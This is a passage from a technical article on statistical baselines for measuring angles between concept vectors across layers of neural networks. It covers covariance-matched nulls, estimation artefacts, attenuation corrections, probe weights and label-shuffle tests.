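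The formula is an approximation because it replaces the random lengths of the vectors with their averages. It works well when many axes share the variance and badly when one dominates. If one axis holds half the variance and the rest is spread thinly over a great many axes, the participation ratio is about 4, which gives a predicted mean squared cosine of 0.25 and a predicted mean absolute cosine of 0.40. For normally distributed vectors, the true values are 0.12 and 0.27. The predictions are too high because a vector with a large coordinate on the dominant axis is also longer, which lowers its cosines. For normally distributed vectors, the formula always overestimates the mean squared cosine unless the variance is equal along every axis that has any.

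Unequal variance also makes the pairs in a set dependent. A vector closely aligned with a dominant axis tends to have large absolute cosines with all the others, so an average over pairs varies more than it would if the pairs were independent. For both reasons, the participation ratio helps explain why a null rises or falls, but a test should use simulated vectors.

The participation ratio also differs from the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curved surface where the data lie. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* notes that published estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rise over the early layers and fall later. It then proves that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from layer to layer in the usual architectures, so those estimates do not track even its relative changes. The proof doesn't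 apply to the participation ratio, which depends on how variance is distributed and can rise through rescaling alone. Published curves of intrinsic dimension therefore can't replace computing the participation ratio from the activations.

### The effect of a shared mean

If all vectors share a mean *m*, their dot products no longer average zero. The expected dot product of two independent vectors is ‖*m*‖² and the expected squared length of each is ‖*m*‖² + tr(Σ), so the average cosine is about

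‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr Σ).

When the squared length of the mean is three times the total variance, the average cosine is 0.75. Unequal variance widens the distribution of cosines around zero, while a shared mean shifts the distribution upwards.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) introduced an early layer-by-layer correction for this effect. It measured how similar a word's representations are across different sentences in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. In that last layer, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word can therefore mean that they are unusually different. To correct for this, Ethayarajh subtracted each layer's average cosine between random words from the similarity between uses of the same word at that layer.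 After this correction, representations of the same word became less similar with depth in all three models.

Newer measurements of this kind have the same problem. Ono and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.997 between random vectors from GPT-2's final layer, compared with 0.192 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, subtracting a baseline of 0.997 leaves at most 0.003, so a small error in the baseline can greatly change the result.

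Ethayarajh's correction applies to cosines between activations. Differences of means don't need it, because the shared mean cancels. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate both text and images. They computed steering vectors from 100 matched pairs per concept, such as happy and sad. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, the average cosine was 0.75 between two random text activations, 0.74 between two image activations and 0.65 between a text and an image activation. After they rescaled the activations to length one and subtracted the midpoint between the text and image means, the averages were 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17. Centring did not change the steering vectors.

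Centring did not, however, make the activations vary equally in all directions. Zeng and colleagues still used the isotropic standard deviation of 0.016 to judge the cosine between the text and image vectors for one concept. By that measure, the cosine of 0.47 for emotion is 30 standard deviations from zero, and the cosine of 0.14 for chaos is 9. They did not report a participation ratio. If it were 20, and if text and image vectors varied along the same directions, the standard deviation would be 0.22. The emotion cosine would then be about 2 standard deviations from zero, and the chaos cosine would be well within the range of chance.

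Concept vectors can also have a nonzero mean that centring the activations does not remove. For example, if the text for the first pole of every concept is longer than the text for its opposite, every difference vector includes a component for length. The matched null has mean zero, so it lacks this component. The real vectors will then look more aligned than the null, which correctly warns the reader that they share a component.

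### Building the null layer by layer

For *K* concept vectors computed as differences of means, the procedure at one layer is as follows.

1. Collect activations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ in the form used for the concept vectors. If each concept vector comes from activations averaged over whole stories, each *h*ᵢ should also be a story average.
2. Subtract their mean from every activation.
3. Estimate Σ from the centred activations.
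4. Draw *K* random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. A convenient method is to multiply each centred activation by its own random number from a standard normal distribution and add up the results. The sum has the covariance of the sample, apart from a scale factor that does not affect cosines.
5. Compute the statistic used for the real concepts, such as the mean absolute cosine.
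6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least a thousand times, and record the mean and the lower percentiles.

The researcher then repeats the six steps at every layer and plots the null beside the real curve. Each draw reuses the same random numbers at every layer, so it yields a complete depth profile for later tests of the trend.

The normal distribution is a reasonable choice because concept vectors are averages. The difference between the means of two random, equal-sized groups of activations has a covariance proportional to Σ and, for large groups, a nearly normal distribution. Vectors computed from shuffled labels have the same covariance for this reason. The weights of a linear probe can have a very different spread from the activations, so step 4 does not represent them.

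A small sample of activations makes their spread look more uneven than it is. For normally distributed data, the reciprocal of the estimated participation ratio is approximately 1/PR + 1/*n*. With 200 activations, a true ratio of 200 is estimated as about 100, and a true ratio of 20 as about 18. The null in the worked example would then fall from 0.19 to 0.08 instead of from 0.18 to 0.06, which understates how much of the trend random vectors reproduce. With 10,000 activations, the larger ratio is estimated as 196. The sample size should therefore be much larger than the participation ratio and equal at every layer.

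The choice of texts determines which variation counts as ordinary. Ono and colleagues estimate each model's mean and covariance from 100,000 samples of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, and use them for all their tests. A broad collection like this describes how the model's activations vary in general, but if the concept vectors come from short stories or factual templates, activations from the same kind of text describe the available directions better. Mixing sources can add irrelevant variance. In Zeng and colleagues' models, a pooled sample of text and images would have a large variance along the direction that separates the two, although that direction has no special role in a vector computed within one modality.

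The choice between raw and centred activations has a larger effect, and centred activations are the right choice for differences of means. Without step 2, the shared mean enters the matrix as if it were a direction of very high variance. When the average cosine between activations is 0.75, the participation ratio of the uncentred matrix is below 1.8, regardless of the rest of the spectrum. The formula would then give typical cosines of about 0.75 in absolute value, and almost any set of difference vectors would look far more orthogonal than this baseline.

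A few extreme coordinates can also dominate Σ. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, found that the largest coordinate of a GPT-2 activation averages 12.9 standard deviations, compared with about 3.7 for a normal distribution of the same width. In a 768-dimensional vector of typical length, a coordinate that large accounts for about a fifth of the squared length. If it varies strongly between texts, it can determine the value of the null by itself. For example, if one coordinate holds half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the matched mean absolute cosine is about 0.27 with that coordinate and 0.025 without it. If the coordinate is extreme only in early layers, the null falls roughly tenfold with depth for this reason alone.

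Removing an extreme coordinate only from the null would make the comparison invalid, since the real concept vectors still contain it. Researchers should compute both curves with and without the coordinate, and report if the conclusion depends on this one coordinate out of thousands. It also helps to leave out the first token of each text, because extreme activations often occur there. Zeng and colleagues did this when they measured anisotropy.

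### How much the choice of null can change a result

Picozzi's study shows that two defensible nulls can give very different baselines. He measured how much each of several language models' next-word predictions differ between every pair of contexts in a set, then subtracted the average of these distances across models. The remainder is specific to a model or a family of models. To test whether different families share structure in this remainder, he compared the six leading directions of each family and found an overlap of 0.698. A null made by shuffling gave 0.025, which suggests that the families share a great deal of structure. Another null, which used random rotations but preserved the size of the displacements, gave 0.636. The size of the displacements therefore accounts for most of the overlap, and the excess was 0.063, or about 9% of the raw value. Picozzi compared models, not layers,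 and his stricter null preserves magnitudes instead of a covariance matrix, but the choice of null matters in the same way for concept vectors.

A result that is significant against one null can also lose its significance against a covariance-matched null. *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) examines Mapper, a method that summarizes a cloud of data points as a graph in order to find subgroups. In data with 1,500 variables, the score for separation between groups was 0.159, which was significant compared with random reassignments of the points to groups. But it was not significant (*p* = 0.24) compared with 200 artificial datasets drawn from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real data, whose scores had a mean of 0.136 and a standard deviation of 0.173. The artificial scores were also skewed, so the paper advises caution in interpreting distances measured in standard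 deviations. The same caution applies to concept vectors, for which the rank of the real value among the simulated ones is the safer measure.

Basavaraj and Kumar's main result concerns a trend across model sizes rather than layers. They studied attention heads, which combine value vectors carrying the content taken from each token. They measured the cosine between a head's output at a token and that token's own value vector. Their baseline was the cosine for a value vector from a random earlier position in the same text. Over nine models and 5,408 heads, the baseline accounted for 48% to 63% of the measured cosine. The measured cosine generally declined with model size, from 0.483 in GPT-2 to 0.340 in the much larger Pythia-6.9B. The baseline also declined, and the difference between the two stayed between 0.14 and 0.21 with no steady trend. The measured cosine alone would have suggested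 that heads in larger models depend less on the token's own value.

### Whether the null absorbs a real effect

The main objection to this null is that training shapes Σ. If a network has learned to represent a concept, its activations vary along that concept's direction, and Σ includes that variation. For example, two equally common classes whose means differ by δ add ‖δ‖²/4 to the variance along δ. The supposedly meaningless random vectors therefore partly reflect the concepts under study. The expected squared cosine between a random draw and any fixed direction is about the share of the total variance along that direction, so a concept that accounts for 10% of the variance will typically have a cosine of about 0.3 with vectors from the null.

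For their third set of random directions, an extreme case, Luo and colleagues took the difference vectors of the 128 pairs, flipped the sign of each at random and averaged them again. This removes the consistent orientation of the pairs but keeps the directions in which they vary. Because 37% of the squared length of the individual differences lay along the original steering vector, the new vectors were often close to it. Their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter of them were above 0.5. Four of the 320 vectors changed the model's behaviour more than the original did, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Luo and colleagues point out that the test cannot compare the steering vector with unrelated alternatives, though they do not consider the test invalid.

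The matched null can hide an increase in orthogonality caused by training, depending on how training changed the layer. Suppose a layer's variance is divided equally among 20 perpendicular concept directions. The participation ratio is 20, and the matched random vectors have a mean absolute cosine of 0.18, while the real concepts have a cosine of 0. The values differ because each random vector mixes the 20 directions, whereas each concept has one to itself. This separation is therefore visible against the null even though Σ contains only concepts. Now suppose training spreads all variation, including the concepts, from 20 directions to 200 without giving any concept its own direction. The mean absolute cosine then falls for both the real concepts and the null, and the comparison shows no effect.

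In this second outcome, the null correctly rejects the claim that concepts become more orthogonal than other vectors with the same spread. It cannot test the claim that training makes the whole space more even and thereby reduces interference between concepts, because it takes the spread as given. Researchers can reduce the problem by also estimating Σ from activations with each class's own mean subtracted, which removes the chosen contrasts, and from text unrelated to the concepts. If the real curve is below the null with all three estimates, the result doesn't depend on how much concept structure Σ contains.

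Neuroscience offers evidence that real data can pass such a test. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals prepared and made reaches. They found the ten leading principal components of the neural activity in each phase, then divided the preparatory variance captured by the movement components by the preparatory variance captured by the preparatory components. This alignment index is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for identical ones, and it was close to 0 in both monkeys.

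Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded activity and computed the index for each pair. The random subspaces were more aligned than the real ones, so the two phases were closer to orthogonal than expected from the covariance alone. Isotropic directions in a space with one dimension per neuron would have been a poor comparison, because activity in motor cortex occupies few effective dimensions. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, a later modelling study, reports participation ratios between 5 and 8 for two monkeys.

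They estimated that covariance from all times in the task, including both preparation and movement. If the two phases use different directions, the combined data spread over more dimensions than either phase alone, and random subspaces drawn from them overlap less. That would have made it harder for the real subspaces to fall below the null, but they still overlapped less than the random ones. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* later used the same index and also found it much smaller than for random subspaces, both in recorded activity and in a simulated network.

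## How estimating the vectors changes the angles between them

The covariance-matched null draws each random vector independently, but researchers rarely estimate real concept vectors that way. Two vectors may share examples, or the estimation method may force the whole set to sum to zero. Sampling noise also makes related concepts look less alike than they are. These effects shift the cosines through estimation alone, and several can vary with depth.

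### Shared negative examples

It is common to compare several concepts with one set of neutral texts. Suppose each concept has *n*₁ positive examples and all concepts share the same *n*₀ negative examples. The vectors for concepts A and B are

v_A = μ_A − μ₀ and v_B = μ_B − μ₀,

so any chance error in the neutral mean μ₀ enters both.

To find the size of this effect, we assume that the activations do not depend on the concepts. The activations for all examples then come from one distribution with covariance Σ, and the means differ only by chance.

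1. The means of A and B come from separate examples, so their errors are independent and add nothing to the expected dot product.
2. The shared mean adds its own expected squared error, tr(Σ)/*n*₀.
3. The expected squared length of each vector is tr(Σ)/*n*₁ + tr(Σ)/*n*₀.

Dividing the expected dot product by the expected squared length gives a cosine of about

n₁ / (n₁ + n₀).

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, pure noise therefore produces a cosine of 0.5. The cosine falls to 0.09 with ten times as many negatives as positives and rises to 0.91 with a tenth as many. Width and covariance hardly affect these values as long as the noise spreads over many directions, because the trace of the covariance cancels.

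Although this value is the same at every layer, it can still create a trend. If the early layers barely represent the concepts, the estimated vectors there are mostly noise and have cosines near 0.5. As the true differences grow with depth, the cosines move towards their true values. If the true vectors for two concepts are perpendicular at every layer, the measured cosine would fall from 0.5 to almost 0.

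Collecting more data removes the error in μ₀, but both vectors still start from the same point. If the three true means are equally far from one another, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors leaving μ₀ meet at 60°. Their cosine is 0.5 even with unlimited data. Giving each concept its own random portion of the neutral texts removes the shared noise but not this triangle. A fair null has to include both effects, so it should simulate the class means, including the shared one, and subtract them as the real analysis does. (Label shuffles reproduce the noise part automatically if they rerun the original recipe.)

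### Subtracting the average of all concepts

Another recipe subtracts the average of all *K* class means from each class mean. The resulting vectors add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore zero as well, and expanding it gives

Σᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ = 0.

If *K* concept vectors have the same length after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine between different vectors is −1/(*K* − 1), which is −0.5 for three concepts, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for a hundred. The mean absolute cosine can't be smaller than the absolute value of this average, so for four such vectors it is at least 0.33 in any network, trained or not. Neural collapse reaches the same average through training, so it is easy to confuse with the effect of subtracting the mean.

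Comparing each class with all the others, as in one-versus-rest designs, has the same effect. With *K* classes of equal size, the difference between one class's mean and the average of the rest is *K*/(*K* − 1) times the difference between that mean and the overall average, so both differences point in the same direction.

When the vectors differ in length, the constraint still applies to their dot products but no longer fixes their average cosine. For example, three vectors of lengths 2, 1 and 1 sum to zero if the longest points in the opposite direction to the other two. Their average cosine is −0.33, compared with −0.5 for three vectors of equal length that sum to zero. The average cosine can therefore change from layer to layer because the relative lengths change.

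Scherbakov and colleagues object to this recipe for a different reason, citing earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues that measured each emotion against the mean of all the others. Most of the other emotions are negative, so a vector for calm built this way largely follows the general axis from negative to positive feeling, and its meaning changes whenever someone adds an emotion to the set. Scherbakov and colleagues instead give every concept its own opposite, so their vectors share no comparison set and are not forced to sum to zero.

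### Concepts that occur together in the data

Separate negative sets don't help if the labels themselves are correlated. Suppose that concept A adds a vector *a* to the activations and concept B adds a vector *b*. If B is more common among the examples with A than among those without it, by a difference in proportion φ, the difference of means for A is

v_A = a + φb.

When each concept occurs in half of the examples, the same reasoning gives v_B = *b* + φ*a*. If *a* and *b* are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two concept vectors is 2φ/(1 + φ²).

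Erogullari and colleagues deliberately created such a correlation in FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial bird images, by pairing each beak type with a particular tail type in 70% of the images. In a simplified version with two beak types and two tail types, φ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The cosine between the estimated beak and tail vectors is then 0.69, even though the network stores the two features in perpendicular directions.

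The cosine also depends on the relative strength of the features, and rises to 0.85 if *a* is three times as long as *b*. If a network represented beaks three times as strongly as tails in its early layers and both equally in its late ones, the cosine would fall from 0.85 to 0.69 even though neither feature changed direction. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the examples so that φ is zero, or by regressing the activations on all the labels at once, which estimates *a* and *b* separately.

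### Noise that hides similarity

Every estimated vector is the true vector plus an error. If the errors of two vectors are independent and spread over many directions, they add almost nothing to the dot product, but they make both vectors longer. The cosine therefore shrinks towards zero.

The reliability *r* of a vector measures how much of it is signal. It is the cosine between two independent estimates, and it approximately equals ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + *s*²), where *s*² is the expected squared length of the error. For two concepts the result is

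observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_A r_B).

Psychologists call this shrinkage attenuation and have long corrected for it in correlations between test scores. In a network, it can produce the whole of a falling curve. Suppose two concepts have a true cosine of 0.6 at every layer, but both vectors become less reliable with depth:

| Layer | True cosine | Reliability of each vector | Observed cosine |
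|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The observed cosine falls to a third of its starting value while the true angle stays the same. Reliability could drop this way if the spread within each class grows faster than the distance between the class means. If the noise shrinks with depth, the same mechanism makes the observed cosine rise.

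Estimation noise shrinks the large cosines between related concepts, but it increases the absolute cosines between truly perpendicular ones. A set that contains both related and unrelated concepts therefore ends up with fewer large cosines and more small, nonzero ones.

### Correcting with split halves

The standard correction estimates the reliability and divides it out. The researcher splits the examples of each concept at random into two halves and computes a vector from each half. The cosine between the two vectors for A gives *r*_A, and the same comparison for B gives *r*_B. The cosine *c* between A's vector from one half and B's vector from the other is then corrected:

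corrected cosine = c / √(r_A r_B).

Taking A and B from different halves also means that the two vectors share no examples, so noise in a common negative set can't raise their cosine.

All three cosines must come from samples of the same size. A vector estimated from the full sample is more reliable than one estimated from half of it. If *r* is the cosine between the vectors from the two halves, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the full-sample reliability as 2*r*/(1 + *r*). In the late layer of the example, a full-sample reliability of 0.3 corresponds to a cosine of 0.176 between halves. Dividing the full-sample cosine of 0.18 by this half-sample reliability would give a corrected cosine of about 1.02, which is impossible.

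Low reliability also makes the correction unstable. If a reliability estimate of 0.3 is off by 0.1, the corrected value in the late layer can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.9. Errors of this size are realistic. For a vector this noisy, the cosine between estimates from the two halves of the examples has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√PR, where PR is the participation ratio of the noise. That is 0.07 when PR is 200 and 0.22 when PR is 20. In the second case, the standard deviation is larger than the cosine's expected value of 0.18, and the estimated reliability would be negative about a fifth of the time. Averaging over many random splits helps only partly, because every split reuses the same examples.

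The correction works for signed cosines but fails if the researcher takes absolute values first. For two perpendicular concepts with a reliability of 0.3 and noise spread over 200 effective dimensions, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.05. Dividing by 0.3 raises it to 0.18, which falsely suggests that the concepts are similar. To avoid this, the researcher can split the data into four separate quarters and multiply the cosine between A and B in the first two quarters by the cosine between A and B in the other two. The errors in the two factors are independent, so the product estimates the attenuated squared cosine without the upward bias.

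More data is often the better remedy. Raising the late layer's reliability from 0.3 to 0.9 takes about 21 times as many examples. If that is impractical, the researcher can instead use about a twenty-first of the examples in the early layer. Both layers then have a reliability of 0.3 and an observed cosine of 0.18. These cosines are too small, but noise no longer creates a false trend with depth.

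### How reliable concept vectors are in practice

Scherbakov and colleagues measured reliability most extensively, for 1,036 concept vectors in three model families. They divided the 1,000 stories per pole into four sets of 250 and compared the resulting vectors at one selected layer per model. The median cosine was 0.988 to 0.990 between vectors from different quarters and 0.994 to 0.995 between vectors from two halves, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts from the quarters. Applying the formula again gives about 0.997 for the full set, so noise has practically no effect on the cosines between these vectors.

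The formula also fits the rise in agreement between their 8-story and 128-story vectors. Extending that curve to 250 stories would give an agreement of only about 0.95 to 0.96, well below the measured 0.988 to 0.990. This is probably because the quarters kept each story with its matched opposite, while the smaller samples drew the two poles independently. By these numbers, matching removed about three quarters of the squared error.

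Reliability also differs between concepts. Vectors converge more slowly when the stories for the two poles use similar words. The vectors for truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism are among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. In a study with few examples, attenuation would be strongest for such subtle contrasts, so their vectors would look more orthogonal to other concept vectors than those for more obvious contrasts.

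Scherbakov and colleagues used split halves to check whether very similar concepts are distinct. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness has a cosine of 0.943 with empathy against indifference and 0.850 with care against harm, compared with a median of 0.163 over all other concepts. The researchers measured the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour across halves, so that shared sampling noise couldn't make the two look more alike. They divided this distance by the noise estimated from how closely the concept's own two halves agreed, expressing both as the sine of an angle. The ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so even the closest neighbours are distinguishable.

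These well-measured vectors are far from orthogonal. At layer 25 of Qwen3-8B, the whole set has a participation ratio of 10.3. For vectors of length one, this is the reciprocal of the mean squared cosine over all pairs, including each vector with itself. The mean squared cosine is therefore about 0.10, and a typical cosine is about 0.3 in size, compared with 0.016 for isotropic directions in a space of this width. The reliability is so high that correcting for noise would barely change the result. However, this result covers only one layer, and testing a claim about depth requires the same check at each layer.

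Some ways of measuring reliability give values that are too high. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and compared vectors from small random subsets with a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and he concluded that about 150 pairs are usually enough for a stable vector.

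The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so part of the agreement is automatic. Even if the activations contained no signal, a vector computed from 150 of those pairs would have a cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55, with the reference. After correcting for the overlap, a measured cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86 between two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs. A measured cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.76. The vectors may well be good enough for steering, but if two concept vectors were each estimated from 100 pairs, a true cosine of 0.6 between them would appear as 0.46.

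A reliability near 1 rules out only random error, because both halves of a dataset contain the same systematic errors. When Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write the stories, the vectors from one model's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with the vectors from the other's. Changing the prompt format around the stories also shifted the vectors in a few common directions. Ten directions account for 71% to 75% of the squared shift, compared with less than 1% for shifts in random directions. A common shift can move many concept vectors closer together or further apart, and splitting the data won't expose it.

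### Orthogonality that the method imposes

Some procedures make vectors orthogonal by design. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization goes through a list of vectors and removes from each one its component along those before it. For a second vector *v* and a first vector *u* of length one, the result is

v′ = v − (v·u)u.

If *v*′ is *v* with its component along *u* removed, the cosine between *v*′ and *u* is zero unless *v* lies exactly along *u*. This holds for two nearly identical concepts, two random vectors, and concepts from an untrained network. The result also depends on the order of the concepts, because the first vector stays as it is while the later ones change. If *v* had a cosine of 0.6 with *u*, *v*′ has a cosine of 0.8 with *v*. If *v* had a cosine of 0.9 with *u*, *v*′ has a cosine of 0.44 with *v*, and it is doubtful whether *v*′ still represents the same concept.

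In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study which internal features make a concept detectable. They estimate directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at each layer of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They then apply Gram–Schmidt and report a largest absolute cosine of 0.069 after the correction. They take this as confirmation that orthogonality is a property of the model's geometry, not an artefact of the processing.

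The conclusion doesn't follow, because Gram–Schmidt makes vectors orthogonal whatever the model is like. The cosines before the correction would be the informative ones, but the paper doesn't report them. It is also unclear which vectors the 0.069 describes, because a complete Gram–Schmidt pass within one layer should leave cosines of zero apart from rounding. The appendix on probe training doesn't mention Gram–Schmidt, and defines the directions used for the main analysis as plain differences of means.

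If 0.069 described uncorrected vectors, it would need a baseline. For isotropic directions in Gemma-2-2B, which is 2,304 wide, 0.069 is 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so at least one pair would be more aligned than chance explains. Under a matched null with a participation ratio of 100, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the largest of six absolute cosines is typically about 0.16. That largest cosine would be below 0.069 in only about 2% of random sets, so the concepts would look more orthogonal than chance. With a participation ratio of 400, it would be below 0.069 in about a third of random sets. The conclusion would therefore depend on how evenly the layer's activations are spread. None of this affects the paper's main experiments, which remove features and measure the consequences.

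Erogullari and colleagues fine-tuned the concept vectors of two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, with their orthogonality penalty, leaving the networks themselves unchanged. Within 300 epochs, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal and largely kept their ability to separate examples with a concept from those without it. Orthogonal vectors that classify well are therefore weak evidence about how a network arranges its concepts, because strongly overlapping vectors can classify about as well in the same network.

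### Probe weights and the inverse covariance

The difference of means depends only on where the classes are centred, but the weights of a probe also depend on how the examples scatter around those centres. Braun gives the formula for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical linear classifier:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ (μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the class means. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the components of the difference along high-variance directions and enlarges those along low-variance ones. As Braun notes, the two recipes agree when the spread is the same in every direction.

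A two-dimensional example shows how far the angles can diverge. Let the mean differences for two concepts be (3, 1) and (3, −1), and let the variance along the second axis be 1. Only the variance along the first axis changes:

| Variance along the first axis | Cosine of mean differences | Cosine of LDA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

If the variance rose from 1 to 3 between two layers, the probe weights would go from strongly aligned to perpendicular, even though the class means stayed the same. A further rise to 9 would make the weights strongly opposed.

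Regularization, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe from fitting noise, also changes the angles. In ridge regression, a common choice, the penalty in effect adds a constant λ to the variance in every direction before the inversion. When λ is very large, the variances become nearly equal, and the probe vector points in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. In the last row of the table, λ = 3 raises the cosine from −0.8 to 0, and λ = 30 raises it to 0.70. A researcher can therefore get almost any cosine between −0.8 and 0.8 from the same activations by changing λ.

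Using the same λ at every layer doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose λ = 30 and the activations grow by a factor of 3.2 from an early to a late layer, with nothing else changing. All variances grow tenfold, so the penalty has relatively less effect, and the cosine falls from 0.70 to 0. Rescaling the activations to the same total variance at each layer before training the probes removes this artefact.

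Logistic regression has no such simple formula, but it has a related weakness when a layer has more dimensions than there are examples. A hyperplane can then usually separate the classes perfectly. Without a penalty on their size, the weights grow for as long as training continues, and their direction depends on when it stops.

Probes also need a different covariance-matched null, because under pure noise the covariance of LDA weights is proportional to Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is 3.2 for differences of means and 4.4 for LDA weights. In a real layer the gap can be much larger and can go in either direction, because a few directions with almost no variance may dominate the inverse. Palit and colleagues avoid those directions by keeping only the 200 leading principal components before they invert the covariance, though they do this only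 when measuring accuracy. This step also raises the baseline, because random vectors confined to 200 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of at least 0.07, compared with 0.02 in the full width of Gemma-2-2B.

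## Shuffled labels

To simulate noise with the right spread, a researcher has to know how the estimation method shapes the noise, which differs between means and probes. A label shuffle avoids this problem by running the original method on the real activations with shuffled labels, so the resulting vectors go through the same steps as the real ones.

1. Reassign the labels at random, keeping the number of examples in each class.
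2. Re-estimate every concept vector from the new labels, with the same estimator, sample sizes and settings, including any centring or regularization.
3. Compute the statistic, such as the mean absolute cosine.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 *B* times, using the same shuffle at every layer, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does when it compares models layer by layer.
5. Count the shuffles whose value is as low as the real one or lower. If there are *k*, the p-value for unusual orthogonality is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

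With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + *B*), so *B* must be large enough for the chosen threshold. Luo and colleagues found that 100 draws were too few for their three comparisons at a threshold of 0.01, because correcting for multiple testing raised the smallest possible p-value to about 0.03. Shuffling takes little compute for differences of means but a lot for probes, which have to be retrained on each shuffle. Six probes at each of 32 layers, with 1,000 shuffles, require 192,000 training runs.

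Some permutation tests leave out step 2 and only rename vectors that have already been computed. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) does this to test whether concepts are arranged alike in two domains, which is a valid use. But renaming can't test the orthogonality claim, because it doesn't change an average over all pairs.

Skipping the re-estimation can also make evidence look too strong. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) studies a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles, using 75 roles in five levels. The evidence that the levels fall in order along this direction was strong when the test permuted the labels but kept the direction fixed. It was weaker when the test rebuilt the direction from each set of permuted labels, so that chance patterns could shape it just as the real labels had.

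The shuffle should give all data from the same independent unit the same label. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) permutes one diagnosis per participant and assigns it to all of that person's EEG segments. Similarly, if each concept vector comes from story averages, the researcher should shuffle labels across stories, not tokens. Token activations vary from word to word, and most of that variation averages out within a story, so a token-level shuffle would produce noise with the wrong spread.

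### Three kinds of shuffle

There are three common ways to reassign the labels, and each tests a different hypothesis.

| Shuffle | What changes | Hypothesis tested |
|---|---|---|
| Label swap | A concept's examples exchange positive and negative labels freely | The concept's positive and negative examples come from the same distribution |
| Sign flip | The two members of a matched pair exchange labels | The members of a pair do not differ systematically |
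| Concept exchange | Examples move from one concept to another | The examples of all concepts come from the same distribution |

A label swap suits examples that the researcher collected independently. When each positive example has a matched negative one, a label swap would break up the pairs and add noise that the real vectors don't contain. By the estimate given earlier, matching removed about three quarters of the squared error in Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors, so for such data the sign flip is the better choice. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the members of pair *i*, the shuffled vector is

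v* = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢdᵢ,

where each εᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that a sign-flip test is exact if the differences are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis. Any consistent difference within the pairs breaks this symmetry, whether or not it is related to the concept. In Luo and colleagues' pairs, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes", so a vector that only separated these two words could pass the test.

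Restricting the shuffle is one way to handle such a confound. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) exchanges labels only between words of equal length, so word length can't explain the result. Similarly, swapping labels only between texts of similar length would leave any length difference in the shuffled concept vectors.

Concept exchange is usually too easy a test for the orthogonality claim. Suppose six concepts have perpendicular vectors of equal length, each estimated from its own matched pairs. If the pairs are shuffled freely among the concepts, every shuffled vector estimates the average of the six. With many examples, the shuffled vectors have cosines near 1 with one another, while the real ones have cosines near 0. This large difference shows only that the six concepts are not all the same. Concept exchange is more useful when the method subtracts the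 average of all concepts from each class mean. The shuffled vectors are then noise, but they sum to zero as the real vectors do, so the null includes the negative average cosine that the subtraction produces.

### Why the null follows each layer's covariance

A difference of means is a weighted sum of activations, Σ*a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. The weight *a*ᵢ is 1/*n*₁ for each of the *n*₁ positive examples and −1/*n*₀ for each of the *n*₀ negative ones, so the weights add up to zero. A label swap keeps the same weights but assigns them to the examples at random. Let *S* be the sample covariance of the activations in the shuffled pool. The shuffled vector then has mean zero and covariance

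(Σᵢaᵢ²) S = (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) S.

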